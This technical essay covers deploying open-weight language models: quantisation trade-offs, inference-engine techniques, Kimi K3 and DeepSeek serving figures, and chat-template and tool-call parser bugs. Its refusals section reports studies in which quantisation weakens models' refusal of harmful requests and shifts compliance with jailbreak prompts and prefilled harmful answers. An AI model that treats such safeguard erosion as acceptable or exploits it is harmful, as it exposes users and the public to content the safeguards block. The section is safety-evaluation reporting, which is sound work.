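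For a while, quantisation seemed to reduce model quality very little. The best-known comparison from that period, "Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death?" (Kurtic and colleagues, 2024), found little loss in the Llama 3.1 family. "Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?" (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) points out that this comparison covered only one model family and averaged the results of its long-document test across tasks and lengths. Most other studies used prompts of under 2,000 tokens and answers of under 100.

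Rare rounding errors matter more in long answers. If rounding sent the model down a different path once every 10,000 tokens on average, it would affect about 1% of 100-token answers but 86% of 20,000-token answers, a normal length for a reasoning model on a hard problem. Many of the affected answers would still be correct, but a long answer has far more chances to go wrong.

Averages can also hide a large loss behind small gains elsewhere. When Lian and colleagues rounded Qwen3-4B to 4 bits by the crudest method, its average on three general tests rose by 1.7 points, but its score on the 30 AIME problems from 2025 fell from 23 correct answers to 15. The versions quantised with GPTQ and AWQ got 22 and 24 right. With only 30 problems, the differences between those two versions and the original mean little, but a loss of eight is harder to dismiss as chance.

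Liu and colleagues tested quantised reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Quantising both weights and activations to 8 bits was close to lossless, as was quantising only the weights to 4 bits with the better methods. Three-bit weights were risky. Quantisation reduced accuracy by up to four times as much on the hardest problems as on the easiest.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines how the errors arise. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 3-bit AWQ cut the MATH-500 score from 85.6% to 47.0% and made the reasoning 4.5 times as long. In 139 of its 265 wrong answers, the quantised model had reached the correct solution while reasoning and then moved on to something else, compared with 19 of the original model's 72. Rounding barely affected mathematical symbols and had most effect where the original model's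 next-token prediction was already uncertain. There, the quantised model more often produced words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which start a new line of reasoning. Making 50 such words less likely shortened the reasoning by 12% to 23% on average without much loss of accuracy.

Studies disagree about whether milder quantisation also makes answers longer. Liu and colleagues found no increase where accuracy held up, and Lotfi and colleagues found little change at 4 bits. But Lian and colleagues found that with 4-bit weights, the reasoning of Qwen3-30B was on average 3.7% longer under GPTQ, 14.4% longer under AWQ and 43% longer under plain rounding.

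Part of the disagreement may come from sampling. Lian and colleagues always took the most likely token, while the other two groups used a temperature of 0.6. They also tested different models, on at most 100 questions per benchmark. All three agree that 3-bit versions of small models write much more text. At 4 bits, a good method probably adds a few per cent to the length, though a deployer should measure it.

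Even a small increase in the length of the reasoning can cancel the gain in speed. In a speed test by Lian and colleagues, 4-bit arithmetic produced 1.2 to 1.4 times as many tokens per second as 16-bit. But on BBH, a mixed set of reasoning problems, their 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds and the 16-bit version took 285. When they made the reasoning 10% longer in another test, on a busy server, the slowest tenth of users waited at least 1,400 seconds for the visible answer, up from 1,050.

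### Long documents and other languages

Mekala and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models on 9,700 examples, including questions about documents of up to 128,000 tokens. Both 8-bit methods lost less than a point on average. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ lost 2.7, and the bitsandbytes library's format lost 6.9. The bitsandbytes result matters because, according to the paper, that format is the default 4-bit option in Hugging Face's software and vLLM.

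Models vary greatly around these averages. With bitsandbytes, Llama-3.1 70B lost 59 points on a multilingual test of finding a fact in a long document, while the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B gained 0.6. Even at 8 bits, Llama-3.1 70B with GPTQ lost 11.1 points on questions about whole novels, although it showed no similar drop when it only had to retrieve facts.

Scores on the multilingual test fell more in other languages than in English. The 4-bit methods lowered English scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points. One of them, Bitsandbytes, lowered scores by 14 points in other widely used languages and by 8.4 points in languages with few Wikipedia articles, such as Swahili and Tamil. The two 8-bit methods stayed within two points of the original model in every group. Someone who tests a 4-bit model only in English could therefore approve it for speakers of other languages, for whom it works much worse.

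### Tool use

An agent that makes many tool calls can recover from some of its own errors, so its final score may not show how many it made. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) compared 4-bit and 16-bit agents on τ²-bench, in which a model helps a simulated customer by calling tools. The final scores were about the same, but the share of calls that named a tool the agent didn't have rose from 19.5% at 16 bits to 38.3% at 4 bits. Almost all the invented names were ones the 16-bit model also sometimes used.

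The benchmark allows ten failed calls before it ends a conversation, so a model can make the extra errors and still finish. With a limit of two, the gap between the precisions was 13 times as wide. A real service may allow fewer failures than the benchmark, since each failed call takes time and some systems stop after one or two.

Lian and colleagues report that quantisation left tool use nearly unchanged. Their 4-bit Qwen3-4B made 7.85 calls per task, compared with 7.56 for the original model, and scored 50.9%, compared with 52.1%. But the call count doesn't show how many calls were invalid, so quantisation could still have increased that number. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit coding agents could match the original's score while using tools differently and failing in different ways.

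The loss may be larger in realistic work. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) cites a study by Dong and colleagues in which 4-bit models lost 1% to 3% on workflow planning and tool calling but 10% to 15% in real-world applications.

### Refusals

Quantisation can also change how often a model refuses requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested quantised versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine cases, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by at least 10 percentage points while a standard measure of text quality stayed within 2 points of the original or improved. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. The largest drop was 68 points, in a GPTQ version of Llama-3.2-1B. With Q4_K_M, the popular GGUF level, no model's refusal rate changed by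 more than 3 points, according to the AI judge that labelled the answers.

Kaya found that plain 4-bit rounding made Llama-3.2-3B more cautious. The model complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 45.0% at 16 bits. It also refused more harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The same rounding made Qwen2.5-3B more compliant, but only when Kaya had already written the start of a harmful answer for it. It continued 24.2% of these answers, up from 18.0%.

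To test whether any error of that size would shift refusals, Kaya added errors of the same size in random or shuffled patterns. Individual patterns moved refusals by a few points either way, but their average effect was close to zero. When Kaya reversed the real rounding error, the estimated effect reversed too. With half the real error, Llama already complied 5.8 points less often, though its predictions of harmless text had barely changed. The direction of the shift depended on which weights went up and which went down, so a deployer can't predict it from the number of bits.

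The two studies partly conflict. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama-3.2-3B refused 23 points less often, while in Kaya's study the plain 4-bit version became more cautious and the AWQ version did not. Kadadekar used direct harmful requests and Kaya used jailbreaks, which may explain some of the difference. Kaya's study is more careful, with a preregistered plan and 800 hand-labelled answers, but it covers only three small models. Neither study shows how quantisation affects refusals in a model the size of K3.

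Individual answers also change for trivial reasons. Kaya's 8-bit versions predicted text almost exactly as well as the originals, yet 3% to 10% of the labels changed on the prompts with a prefilled start. The labels changed in both directions, with no clear change in the overall rate.

This affects how to read *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026), which counted how many refusals turned into compliance when the cache was stored in fewer bits. For Mixtral-8x7B, 15.8% of refusals turned into compliance at 4 bits, but 10.0% had already done so at 8 bits, and the overall refusal rate rose slightly at 4 bits. At 2 bits, 95.8% of refusals disappeared and the overall refusal rate fell from 37.5% to 6.6%, a drop far too large to be explained by chance.

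### Choosing a precision and testing it

The safest starting point is the format the developer published. If the developer trained the model for 4 bits, as with K3, the deployer should keep those weights and the recommended activation format. If the release is in 16 bits and is too large or slow, the next option to try is 8 bits, using FP8 on chips that support it and 8-bit integers otherwise.

If that still doesn't fit, 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations are a reasonable choice, using GPTQ or AWQ on a server or Q4_K_M on a laptop. The calibration text should resemble the real work. Three-bit weights are a last resort. A larger model at 4 bits may work better than a small one at 16. It is best to quantise the KV cache later, in a separate step, because otherwise a drop in quality could come from either change.

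The deployer then needs results from the original model for comparison. If the original is too big for the available hardware, renting a larger machine for a few hours is better than relying on published scores, because the deployer can use the same engine, prompt format and sampling settings for both versions. It also helps to test an 8-bit version, because if it changes as many individual answers as the 4-bit version, those changes are weak evidence that 4-bit quantisation has damaged the model.

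The test prompts should come from the actual task, and include the longest documents and every language that users will bring. For each prompt, the deployer should compare:

- whether each version's answer is correct
- how many tokens it used, and whether it hit the length limit
- how many tool calls failed, even if the agent recovered
- whether it refused, on both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar

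A hundred prompts are usually too few to detect a loss in accuracy from quantisation. Suppose the 4-bit version breaks 5% of the answers and fixes 2%, a net loss of 3 points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2.6 points, so the loss could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 0.8 points. Before seeing the results, the deployer should decide how large a loss is acceptable.

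Tokens per second can also be a misleading measure of speed, because a quantised model may use more tokens per answer. A version that generates 30% more tokens per second but uses 14% more tokens per answer completes only about 14% more answers in the same time. For a reasoning model, the useful measure is the cost per correct answer at the expected number of users.

Any new quantised version should go through the same test, even if it has the same number of bits as the old one. Kaya made two versions of Qwen2.5-3B at 5 bits per weight, one with llama.cpp and one with a different program. Only the version made with the other program continued harmful answers more often than the original model.

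## The inference engine: serving many users at once

A programmer can load a small model and get an answer from it with a few lines of Python. Such a script finishes answering one prompt before it starts on the next. If ten people use it at once, the last one waits for nine answers, and anyone who sends a long document delays everyone behind them. The script also leaves most of the GPU idle. An inference engine handles many conversations at the same time, and most of its techniques let the GPU do more useful work for each byte it reads from memory.

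### Why a batch is cheaper

To write one token, a GPU must read all the active weights but does relatively little arithmetic with them. For example, a GPU that reads 2 TB per second and performs 400 trillion operations per second takes 8 milliseconds to read the 16 GB of weights in a dense model with 8 billion parameters. The arithmetic for one token, at about two operations per parameter, takes 0.04 milliseconds. The GPU could therefore do the arithmetic for about 200 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once.

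Prefill can use that capacity because the engine already has the whole prompt. A 2,000-token prompt takes 80 milliseconds of arithmetic but still only 8 milliseconds to read the weights, so computation limits the speed. In decode, each token depends on the one before, so with a single user the GPU processes only one token each time it reads the weights, and memory bandwidth limits the speed.

Batching lets many users share each reading of the weights. Suppose 50 people are each 4,000 tokens into a conversation with this model. The GPU reads the weights once per step and applies them to 50 tokens, but it also has to read 50 separate KV caches of about 0.5 GB each. A step takes 21 milliseconds, up from about 8 with one user. Each user's speed falls from 121 tokens a second to 47, while the total rises to nearly 2,400. The GPU costs the same per hour, so each token costs about a twentieth as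 much.

The same trade-off shows up in cost estimates for real hardware. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost of running DeepSeek R1 on H100s at $1.19 per million tokens when each user gets 40 tokens a second, and at $4.20 when each gets 70. On GB300s the cost rises from $0.08 to $0.18.

### Continuous batching and paged memory

The simplest way to batch requests is to collect, say, eight, start them together and wait for all of them to finish. If seven answers take 100 tokens and one takes 2,000, seven of the eight places are empty for 95% of the run. Continuous batching, which *Speculative Pre-Positioning* (2026) credits to Yu and colleagues (2022), re-forms the batch after every step, so a waiting request can take the place of a finished one immediately.

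Processing a long prompt can stall other users' answers, so engines split prompts into chunks and process each chunk alongside the ongoing answers. A very long prompt can still use up each step's entire token allowance for many steps in a row. In a study of traffic from AI agents, vLLM (2026) limited each request to 512 prompt tokens per step. With DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300s, this raised total throughput by up to 93%. The output speed that nine in ten users could count on rose to about 2.3 times its previous level, but users with long prompts waited longer for their first token.

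Memory also limits batch size. The length of an answer isn't known in advance, and if the engine reserves space for the longest possible conversation, most of that space stays empty. For the 8-billion-parameter model, reserving space for 32,000 tokens takes 4.2 GB, and a 2,000-token chat uses only a sixteenth of it.

vLLM's original contribution, PagedAttention, borrows a solution from operating systems. The engine divides the cache memory into small pages of, say, 16 tokens each and hands out a new page only when a conversation has filled the last one. A table records which pages belong to which conversation, so they can lie anywhere in memory. Each conversation then wastes less than one page, and sixteen short chats fit where one reservation stood before.

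### Reusing the start of a prompt

Pages also let conversations share memory through prefix caching. The engine computes a fingerprint for each full page of tokens, based on that page and everything before it. If a new request begins with the same tokens as an earlier one, the engine reuses the stored pages and skips that part of prefill. The match has to be exact from the first token, so an operator who puts the current time at the top of the system prompt gets almost no benefit.

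Agents depend heavily on this technique because they send the whole conversation back to the model after every tool call. vLLM's study used AgentX, a benchmark that SemiAnalysis built from recordings of real coding sessions. The median session had 43 turns, and the median request had 142,000 tokens of input but only 444 of output. The engine had already processed more than 96% of the input. At that rate, a median-length request leaves fewer than 6,000 tokens to prefill.

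GPU memory can't hold the cache of every paused session, so engines move some of it to ordinary memory or disk and fetch it later. In vLLM's tests, every method of balancing the load by sending sessions to less busy GPUs did worse than returning each session to the GPU it had used before. The transferred data took up memory that could have held other conversations.

### Separate machines for prefill and decode

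Large services often run prefill and decode on different machines, an arrangement called disaggregation. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how SGLang does it. For each request, the engine pairs a prefill server with a decode server. The decode server reserves memory for the cache, then the prefill server processes the prompt and sends over the results. The decode server can then generate the answer without being interrupted by other users' prompts.

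Each side can also divide the model across its chips in its own way. For Kimi K3's prefill, LMSYS used pipeline parallelism with eight stages and streamed chunks of the prompt through them. Its peak throughput was about 1.7 times that of a layout combining tensor and expert parallelism. vLLM found such pipelines poorly suited to agent traffic, where a turn may add only a few hundred new tokens, too few to keep all the stages busy. Both results can be right because LMSYS tested fresh prompts of about 8,000 tokens. An operator choosing a layout therefore needs to know how much of its traffic is new text.

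The two sides also need matching capacity, because adding GPUs to the faster one doesn't increase the number of requests served. vLLM's method measures how many requests a second each side can handle alone, then sets the ratio from that. If a group of prefill GPUs can handle six requests a second and a decode group can handle two, each prefill group needs three decode groups.

### Drafting and verifying

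Batching lowers the cost per token but doesn't speed up individual answers. Speculative decoding does, by using the arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens. The large model then processes them all in one pass, as it would a short prompt, and produces its own probabilities for every position. The engine accepts the proposed tokens from left to right until it rejects one, then replaces that token and discards the rest. If it accepts them all, the same pass supplies one more token.

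Suppose the large model gives token x the probability p(x), and the draft model gives it q(x). The engine accepts a proposed x with probability

min(1, p(x) ÷ q(x))

and after a rejection draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)).

In the earlier example, the large model gives "Mercury", "The" and "It" probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%. If the draft model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%, the engine always accepts "Mercury" and "It" but accepts "The" only half the time. That yields "Mercury" in 50% of cases, "The" in 20% and "It" in 10%. In the remaining 20%, the engine rejects "The" and always replaces it with "Mercury", the only token to which the draft model gave a lower probability than the large model did. The totals are 70%, 20% and 10%, the same as the large model's probabilities.

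This works for any pair of distributions. The chance of proposing and accepting x is the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which leaves a shortfall of p(x) − q(x) wherever p(x) is larger. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so the chance of a rejection equals the sum of these shortfalls. The replacement rule adds each token's shortfall back to its probability, bringing the total to p(x). A poor draft model therefore makes the service slower without changing the distribution of its answers, provided that p already includes the temperature and top-p settings. A particular answer may still differ from the one the service would have given without drafting.

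The speedup from drafting varies widely. *Lossless but Not Free* (2026) tested small models on consumer hardware. In its main run, the large model accepted the first proposed token 75.4% of the time but the fourth only 35.9%. The best set-up was 1.57 times as fast as running without drafting, but three others were slower than running without it.

A busy server has less spare computing capacity for checking proposals. LMSYS found that in ordinary chat with K3, a typical step checked eight positions and rejected five. LMSYS therefore drops proposals that are unlikely to pass, before the large model processes them. With 256 requests at once, this raised throughput by 68% on chat and 24% on maths problems, compared with checking every proposal. With fewer than eight requests, it made no difference or slowed serving slightly.

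### What Kimi K3 required

With most models, the engine can cut a stored prefix cache at any token and reuse the part before it. This doesn't work for K3 because most of its layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), which overwrites its fixed-size summary of the conversation at every token. The engine can't recover an earlier summary from a later one, so to reuse a prompt it needs a copy of the summary saved exactly where the reused text ends.

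When LMSYS ran K3 across eight GPUs, each of those copies took about 54 MB per GPU, while the ordinary cache for the other 24 layers took only 27 KB per token. For a conversation of 142,000 tokens, saving a copy every 128 tokens would take about 60 GB per GPU, compared with less than 4 GB for the ordinary cache.

Engines had dealt with this by storing summaries in large blocks and allowing matches only at the end of a block. According to vLLM's (2026) preview of its K3 support, two requests could share almost their entire prompt and still reuse none of it because the shared part didn't fill the same block. The new design keeps the large blocks but lets the engine register a summary at a finer boundary inside one. When a later request matches, the engine gives it a private copy of the summary to change, so the shared version stays intact.

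The engine also has to choose which copies to keep. vLLM always saves one at the end of a prompt, since an agent's next turn usually repeats that prompt and adds to it. Operators can also have vLLM save copies at regular intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. When many requests share a beginning, such as a long tool description, vLLM saves a copy the second time that beginning appears.

Disaggregation needed new code too, because the summaries and the ordinary cache have to arrive together. The prefill and decode machines may use different block sizes, which can leave part of a block unfilled after a transfer. vLLM sets that part to zero so that data from another user's earlier request can't leak in.

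Speculative decoding has the same overwriting problem, since a rejected token has already changed the summary. LMSYS saves the small inputs to each update and replays only the accepted ones, which takes about a thirty-second of the memory that full copies would. An early version recalculated one of those inputs with a slightly different formula, so the stored summary slowly drifted while the answers still looked correct. The proof that verification preserves the model's distribution assumes correct probabilities, so it doesn't rule out this kind of error.

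Much of the remaining work went into kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU. K3 initially needed hundreds of them for every token, and starting each one takes time. vLLM cut one preparatory step from 870 microseconds to 34, which made responses with drafting 6% faster. Merging the last operations of the expert layers gained another 7% to 8%. vLLM's fastest 4-bit code also didn't support the unusual activation function that K3's experts use, so without new code the experts would have run on a slower path.

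With all this in place, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 GB300 GPUs. Speculative decoding raised that to 370, using the method from *DSpark* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), developed at DeepSeek and Peking University. A DSpark draft model proposes a block of tokens at once, up to seven in vLLM's version for K3, and estimates how likely each is to pass K3's check. LMSYS trained its own draft model for K3 and reached about 423 tokens a second.

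Comparing 118 with 370 tokens a second somewhat overstates the gain from drafting, because vLLM measured 118 on random text and 370 on prompts from a benchmark category where the next token is easy to predict. Each step yielded about 4.73 tokens on coding and similar tasks, compared with 2.61 on creative writing. If a step takes equally long in both cases, creative writing would run at about 200 tokens a second, which is still a large gain over 118 but less than triple.

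The work came from several organisations and at least one individual.

| Contributor | What they supplied for K3 in vLLM |
|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Details of the design before release, the first version of the model code and of KDA prefix caching, and FlashKDA, a kernel for reading prompts |
| vLLM's developers, including the company Inferact | The general cache manager, prompt and output handling, launch instructions and a trained draft model |
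| NVIDIA | Kernels for KDA decode and for K3's links between distant layers, and help with 4-bit experts |
| AMD | Initial support for its own GPUs |
| Shikhar Mishra | A faster FlashKDA for H100s, which vLLM adapted to GB300s within a day |
| DeepSeek and Peking University | The DSpark method |

According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, Moonshot also published a communication library for mixture-of-experts models and tools for running agents at scale. The new cache code is part of vLLM's core, so other models that mix the two kinds of attention benefit from it. But vLLM had it ready for launch because Moonshot shared the design early and wrote some of the code. If a developer only uploaded the weights of such a model, the engine teams couldn't start work until release day.

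### DeepSeek's disclosure and the attempt to match it

Open engines have not always performed nearly as well as the ones model developers run themselves. In early 2025, DeepSeek published figures for 24 hours of its own service, from 27 to 28 February. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reports 608 billion input tokens, 56.3% of them from cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Each user received 20 to 22 tokens a second on average. A machine with eight H800 GPUs processed about 73,700 input tokens a second during prefill, including cached tokens, or generated about 14,800 tokens a second during decode.

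Pandaily's *DeepSeek Discloses A Theoretical Cost-Profit Ratio of 545%* adds that the service occupied 226.75 machines on average. This is consistent with the stated speeds, at which the day's input would need about 95 machines and its output about 131, or 226 to 227 in all. At $2 per GPU-hour, 226.75 machines would cost $87,072 a day.

The advertised profit margin of 545% is far less reliable. It is calculated as if DeepSeek had charged the R1 price for every token, which would have brought in $562,027. But the Chinese outlet 智东西 (2025) explains that the V3 model cost less, the website and app were free, and customers got a discount at night.

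In May 2025, the SGLang team tried to reproduce the system with open software and 12 machines, each with eight H100s. The table compares throughput per machine, excluding cached input.

| | Input tokens per second | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's live service | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek's own test profile | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang with simulated features | 59,337 | 17,373 |

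SGLang's highest output figure comes from shorter conversations, of 2,000 tokens instead of about 4,000. The last row is the closest comparison with DeepSeek's profile and falls about 5% to 7% short of it. However, the team simulated both perfect balance among the experts in prefill and the effect of drafting in decode. It also tested each phase alone, as if the other had unlimited capacity. LMSYS reports a wait of two to five seconds for the first token and then about ten tokens a second, half of DeepSeek's average speed, a difference users would have noticed.

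LMSYS estimated the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, a fifth of DeepSeek's API price. At $2 per GPU-hour, that estimate covers only the decode machines. LMSYS showed that open software could come close to DeepSeek's throughput, but it did not show that anyone could run the whole service for a fifth of the price.

Newer hardware and software soon improved on these numbers. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (September 2025) reports 13,386 output tokens a second per GPU, 4.8 times the H100 result. On the older H200, vLLM has reached 2,200 tokens a second per GPU with DeepSeek's models, or 17,600 for an eight-GPU machine.

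By September 2026, vLLM could run 48 agent sessions with Moonshot AI's K3 on 16 GB300s, at a speed of at least 62.7 tokens a second for about nine users in ten. Each GPU handled 11,800 tokens a second by AgentX's count, which includes cached tokens. At a reuse rate of 96%, more than 11,000 of those tokens would be text that the engine had already processed. According to vLLM's K3 recipe, throughput runs on GB200 and AMD hardware also used a preset acceptance rate for drafted tokens. Such results are useful for comparing engines on the same benchmark, but an operator will probably get different numbers from its own traffic.

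### What day-0 support includes

Engine developers use the term "day-0 support" when their software can run a model on the day its weights are released. For K3, vLLM's package contained the model code, parsers and kernels, ready-made software images for NVIDIA and AMD machines, launch commands, and examples. The developers had also run accuracy tests through a working server, where K3 scored 93.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, compared with 93.5% in Moonshot's own evaluation.

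Moonshot announced K3 in mid-July 2026 and released the weights later that month. vLLM's developers had proposed this gap so they could test against a final checkpoint rather than a changing one. Selected hosts also used the time. Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now* describes running pre-release builds of both vLLM and SGLang. Umans had no such partnership and relied on the public versions.

Day-0 support takes more work when a model's design is newer. vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi-K2.7-Code*, tells operators to reuse the method for K2.6 because the two models share an architecture. For MiniMax M3, vLLM had to integrate a new form of sparse attention (vLLM, 2026). It now offers day-0 support for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which adds sparse attention to K3's mixture.

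An inference engine's initial support for a new model is rarely fast. The PyTorch machine-learning project tracked SGLang's support for DeepSeek V4 Pro on GB300s from April to June 2026. Throughput rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per GPU, at about 50 tokens a second per user. Only the June result includes speculative decoding, but with it off in both months, throughput at 40 tokens a second per user still roughly doubled. Some of the gains came from bug fixes. In one run, a one-line correction to a number format raised the acceptance rate for drafted tokens from 0.57 to 0.70. The model worked poorly on AMD chips for the first few days, but SemiAnalysis measured an improvement of more than 100 times by day 26.

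The deployer still has to choose a layout for the available chips and the right communication method between them, set the memory limits, and test with real traffic. vLLM launched K3 with prefix caching off by default, so an operator who didn't turn it on would have recomputed every agent's conversation at every turn. In a disaggregated service, a health check can pass without testing the transfer between machines, so the advice in the recipe is to send a real question and then read the logs. The launch-day AMD image lacks later fixes required for drafting. On AMD machines, turning on one particular setting by itself can also make two parts of the software use different memory layouts for the expert weights. The server then keeps running and returns corrupted text without an error message.

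## Chat templates and tool-call parsers

An engine can compute every token correctly and still return bad answers if the prompt reaches the model in the wrong format. The chat template sets this format, and the parser reads the model's output. Both are small pieces of code, but in one well-documented case, faults in them caused a deployment to lose more than four-fifths of its tool calls.

### From messages to one sequence

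The table shows the two messages from the Moon and Mercury example before and after the server applies ChatML, a layout used by the Qwen models and many others. The words in italics stand for control tokens and line breaks. A control token is a single vocabulary entry that only marks structure.

| Part | Before: what the client sends | After: what the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Role "system", text "Answer in one sentence." | *start marker* system *line break* Answer in one sentence. *end marker* *line break* |
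| Question | Role "user", text "Is the Moon or Mercury larger?" | *start marker* user *line break* Is the Moon or Mercury larger? *end marker* *line break* |
| Cue to reply | Nothing | *start marker* assistant *line break* |

The model receives the right-hand column as one unbroken sequence. If the application offers tools, the template must also insert their definitions, the model's earlier calls and their results. Most of the faults described below arose in these extra parts, so a short greeting is a poor test of a template.

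### Why a near miss does damage

During chat training, the same layout precedes every answer, so the model learns to reply after exactly that pattern. An extra line break that a person would hardly notice can put a token where it never appeared in training, because many tokenizers have one token for a single line break and a different one for two in a row.

The engine accepts any sequence of valid token IDs, so it doesn't report an error. It computes the scores, picks a token and continues. The deployer sees only a model that seems less capable than its published results suggest.

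The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a missing newline or a trailing space can significantly degrade a deployed model. The Laguna developers had this problem because their reinforcement learning kept the model's tokens exactly as generated, while a production server rebuilds each conversation from text. They now render the whole history through the production template after every generation step and stop if any character differs from the training record.

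*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) shows what happens when the layout is completely wrong. This one-billion-parameter Brazilian-Portuguese model was trained on a plain-text instruction format, not a chat template. When its developers tried ChatML and two other common chat layouts, its answers were completely off topic. The case is extreme because the model's tokenizer doesn't even contain the markers for those layouts. But the tokenizer also came without a template, so a programmer who calls the usual formatting function gets a wrong layout by default.

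Even the right template can cause errors if it is applied incorrectly. Some models need a special token at the start of the text, and the template already includes it. A program that renders the text first and tokenizes it afterwards may add a second copy, which Hugging Face warns can hurt performance.

### How Kimi K2 lost most of its tool calls

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how one engineer tracked down three such faults in Kimi K2. The engineer ran a 4,000-request benchmark that Moonshot AI had built for checking other companies' deployments. Moonshot's two official endpoints produced 1,286 and 1,301 tool calls, all of them valid. The same model on vLLM produced 248, of which 218 were valid. In most of the remaining requests, the model had simply written text and stopped.

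The engineer then applied the chat template outside vLLM and sent the finished prompt to a simpler endpoint that continues whatever text it receives. Most of the failures disappeared, so the weights and the arithmetic were fine, and the fault had to be in how vLLM called the template.

The prompts lacked the cue to reply (the last row of the table above). K2's formatting function would add this cue if the caller asked for it, but it accepted the option through a catch-all for extra arguments instead of naming it in its definition. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that a function named explicitly, so it dropped the request without a warning. Each program followed a reasonable rule, but together they produced prompts that ended straight after the user's message. Moonshot changed K2's published files to name the option, and the engineer proposed changing vLLM to pass on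 standard template options even when a function accepted them through a catch-all.

The second fault appeared in conversations with earlier tool calls. When a model calls a tool without writing anything to the user, the text of its message is empty. vLLM converted that empty text into its standard internal form, a list containing one empty item. K2's template could handle only plain text, so it printed the list as code, including the brackets and quotation marks, where the model's earlier message should have been. Moonshot rewrote the template to accept both forms. Fireworks AI's *The Benchmark Gap* reports a similar fault with the later Kimi K2.5, in which a stray "none" in the prompt confused the model.

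The third fault was in the parser. K2's format for tool-call IDs combines the word "functions", the tool's name and a number, as in "functions.search:2". vLLM's parser found the tool's name by splitting the ID at the dot. Sometimes the model wrote only "search:2", and the parser failed and discarded an otherwise sound call. Moonshot's engineers explained that the model was often copying IDs from the conversation history. If an application had used another model earlier, the history could contain IDs in that model's style.

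Moonshot's own API avoids this by renaming all old call IDs to K2's format before they reach the model. That step is not part of the weights or the template, so every other host has to implement it. The engineer also found that K2 produced far fewer malformed IDs once the two prompt faults were gone.

After the fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 calls were valid and 318 failed validation, according to the final table. (The article's prose gives 971 and 316.) The number of valid calls more than quadrupled, but nearly a quarter of the attempts still failed, while Moonshot's endpoints had no failures. The table's precision of 82% and recall of 85% imply that the model also made about 240 calls where the benchmark expected none and missed about 190 expected ones.

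Both template fixes went into the small files that accompany the weights, so anyone who kept an older copy of K2 still had the faults. vLLM's article lists the first revisions that are safe to use.

### Restricting the output to declared tools

Many of the 318 remaining errors occurred because the model called a tool that the current request didn't offer, such as an image generator that had appeared earlier in the conversation. Moonshot's API prevents this with a component called the Enforcer, which uses constrained decoding. vLLM had no equivalent for K2 at the time.

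Before picking each token, an engine that uses constrained decoding works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output. It sets the probability of all the others to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. Suppose a request declares two tools, "search" and "get_weather", and the model is about to write a tool's name. The model gives the undeclared "img_gen" a probability of 60%, "search" 30% and "get_weather" 10%. Removing "img_gen" raises the other two to 75% and 25%. In practice, a name often takes several tokens, so the engine repeats the check for each one.

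This restriction guarantees a valid tool name but not a sensible choice of tool. In the example, the model mostly favoured generating an image, so a search may not help the user. The restriction would also block the undeclared tool names that 4-bit agents often produced in *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, but it would not make the agents choose better.

Moonshot's record of zero invalid calls comes from the model together with the Enforcer and the renaming of old IDs, so a deployer shouldn't expect the same figure from the weights alone.

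vLLM supported constrained tool calls for Kimi K3 at launch, using the XGrammar library. The constraint is on by default, but according to the vLLM code it applies only when the client either requires a tool call or lets the model choose whether to make one and marks at least one tool as strict.

### Harmony and the gpt-oss templates

OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models on its own format, called Harmony. Every message the model writes belongs to a channel: "analysis" for reasoning, "commentary" for function calls and for plans the user may see, and "final" for the answer. A system message at the top of the prompt gives the date, the reasoning level and the list of valid channels. A separate developer message contains the deployer's instructions and any function definitions. If instructions conflict, the model should give priority to the system message, then the developer message, then the user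 message.

OpenAI says that using the Harmony format correctly is critical to getting the best performance from its gpt-oss models. On the page for its formatting library, it says the models will not work correctly without Harmony. But it also tells people who use vLLM, Ollama or a hosting company that they needn't be concerned about the format, because the software or host handles it.

In a discussion on Hugging Face, users soon found mistakes in that formatting by comparing the template published with gpt-oss-120b to OpenAI's written guide. When the model wrote a plan for the user to see before calling a function, the template put that text in the private reasoning. The template also wrote only "json" to mark the type of a call's input, while the model writes a control token before that word. One user also noticed that the default settings file didn't list the token that ends a function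 call as a stop token, so the model kept generating after the call and went "off the rails".

The template was correct in at least one place where it differed from the guide. One user, citing the guide, complained that the template closed the model's earlier answers with the wrong marker. An OpenAI employee replied that the guide was wrong and the company's library was right. Hugging Face's maintainers had copied the library's behaviour because the specification was still changing during development. A deployer who changed the template to match the guide could have broken a part that worked.

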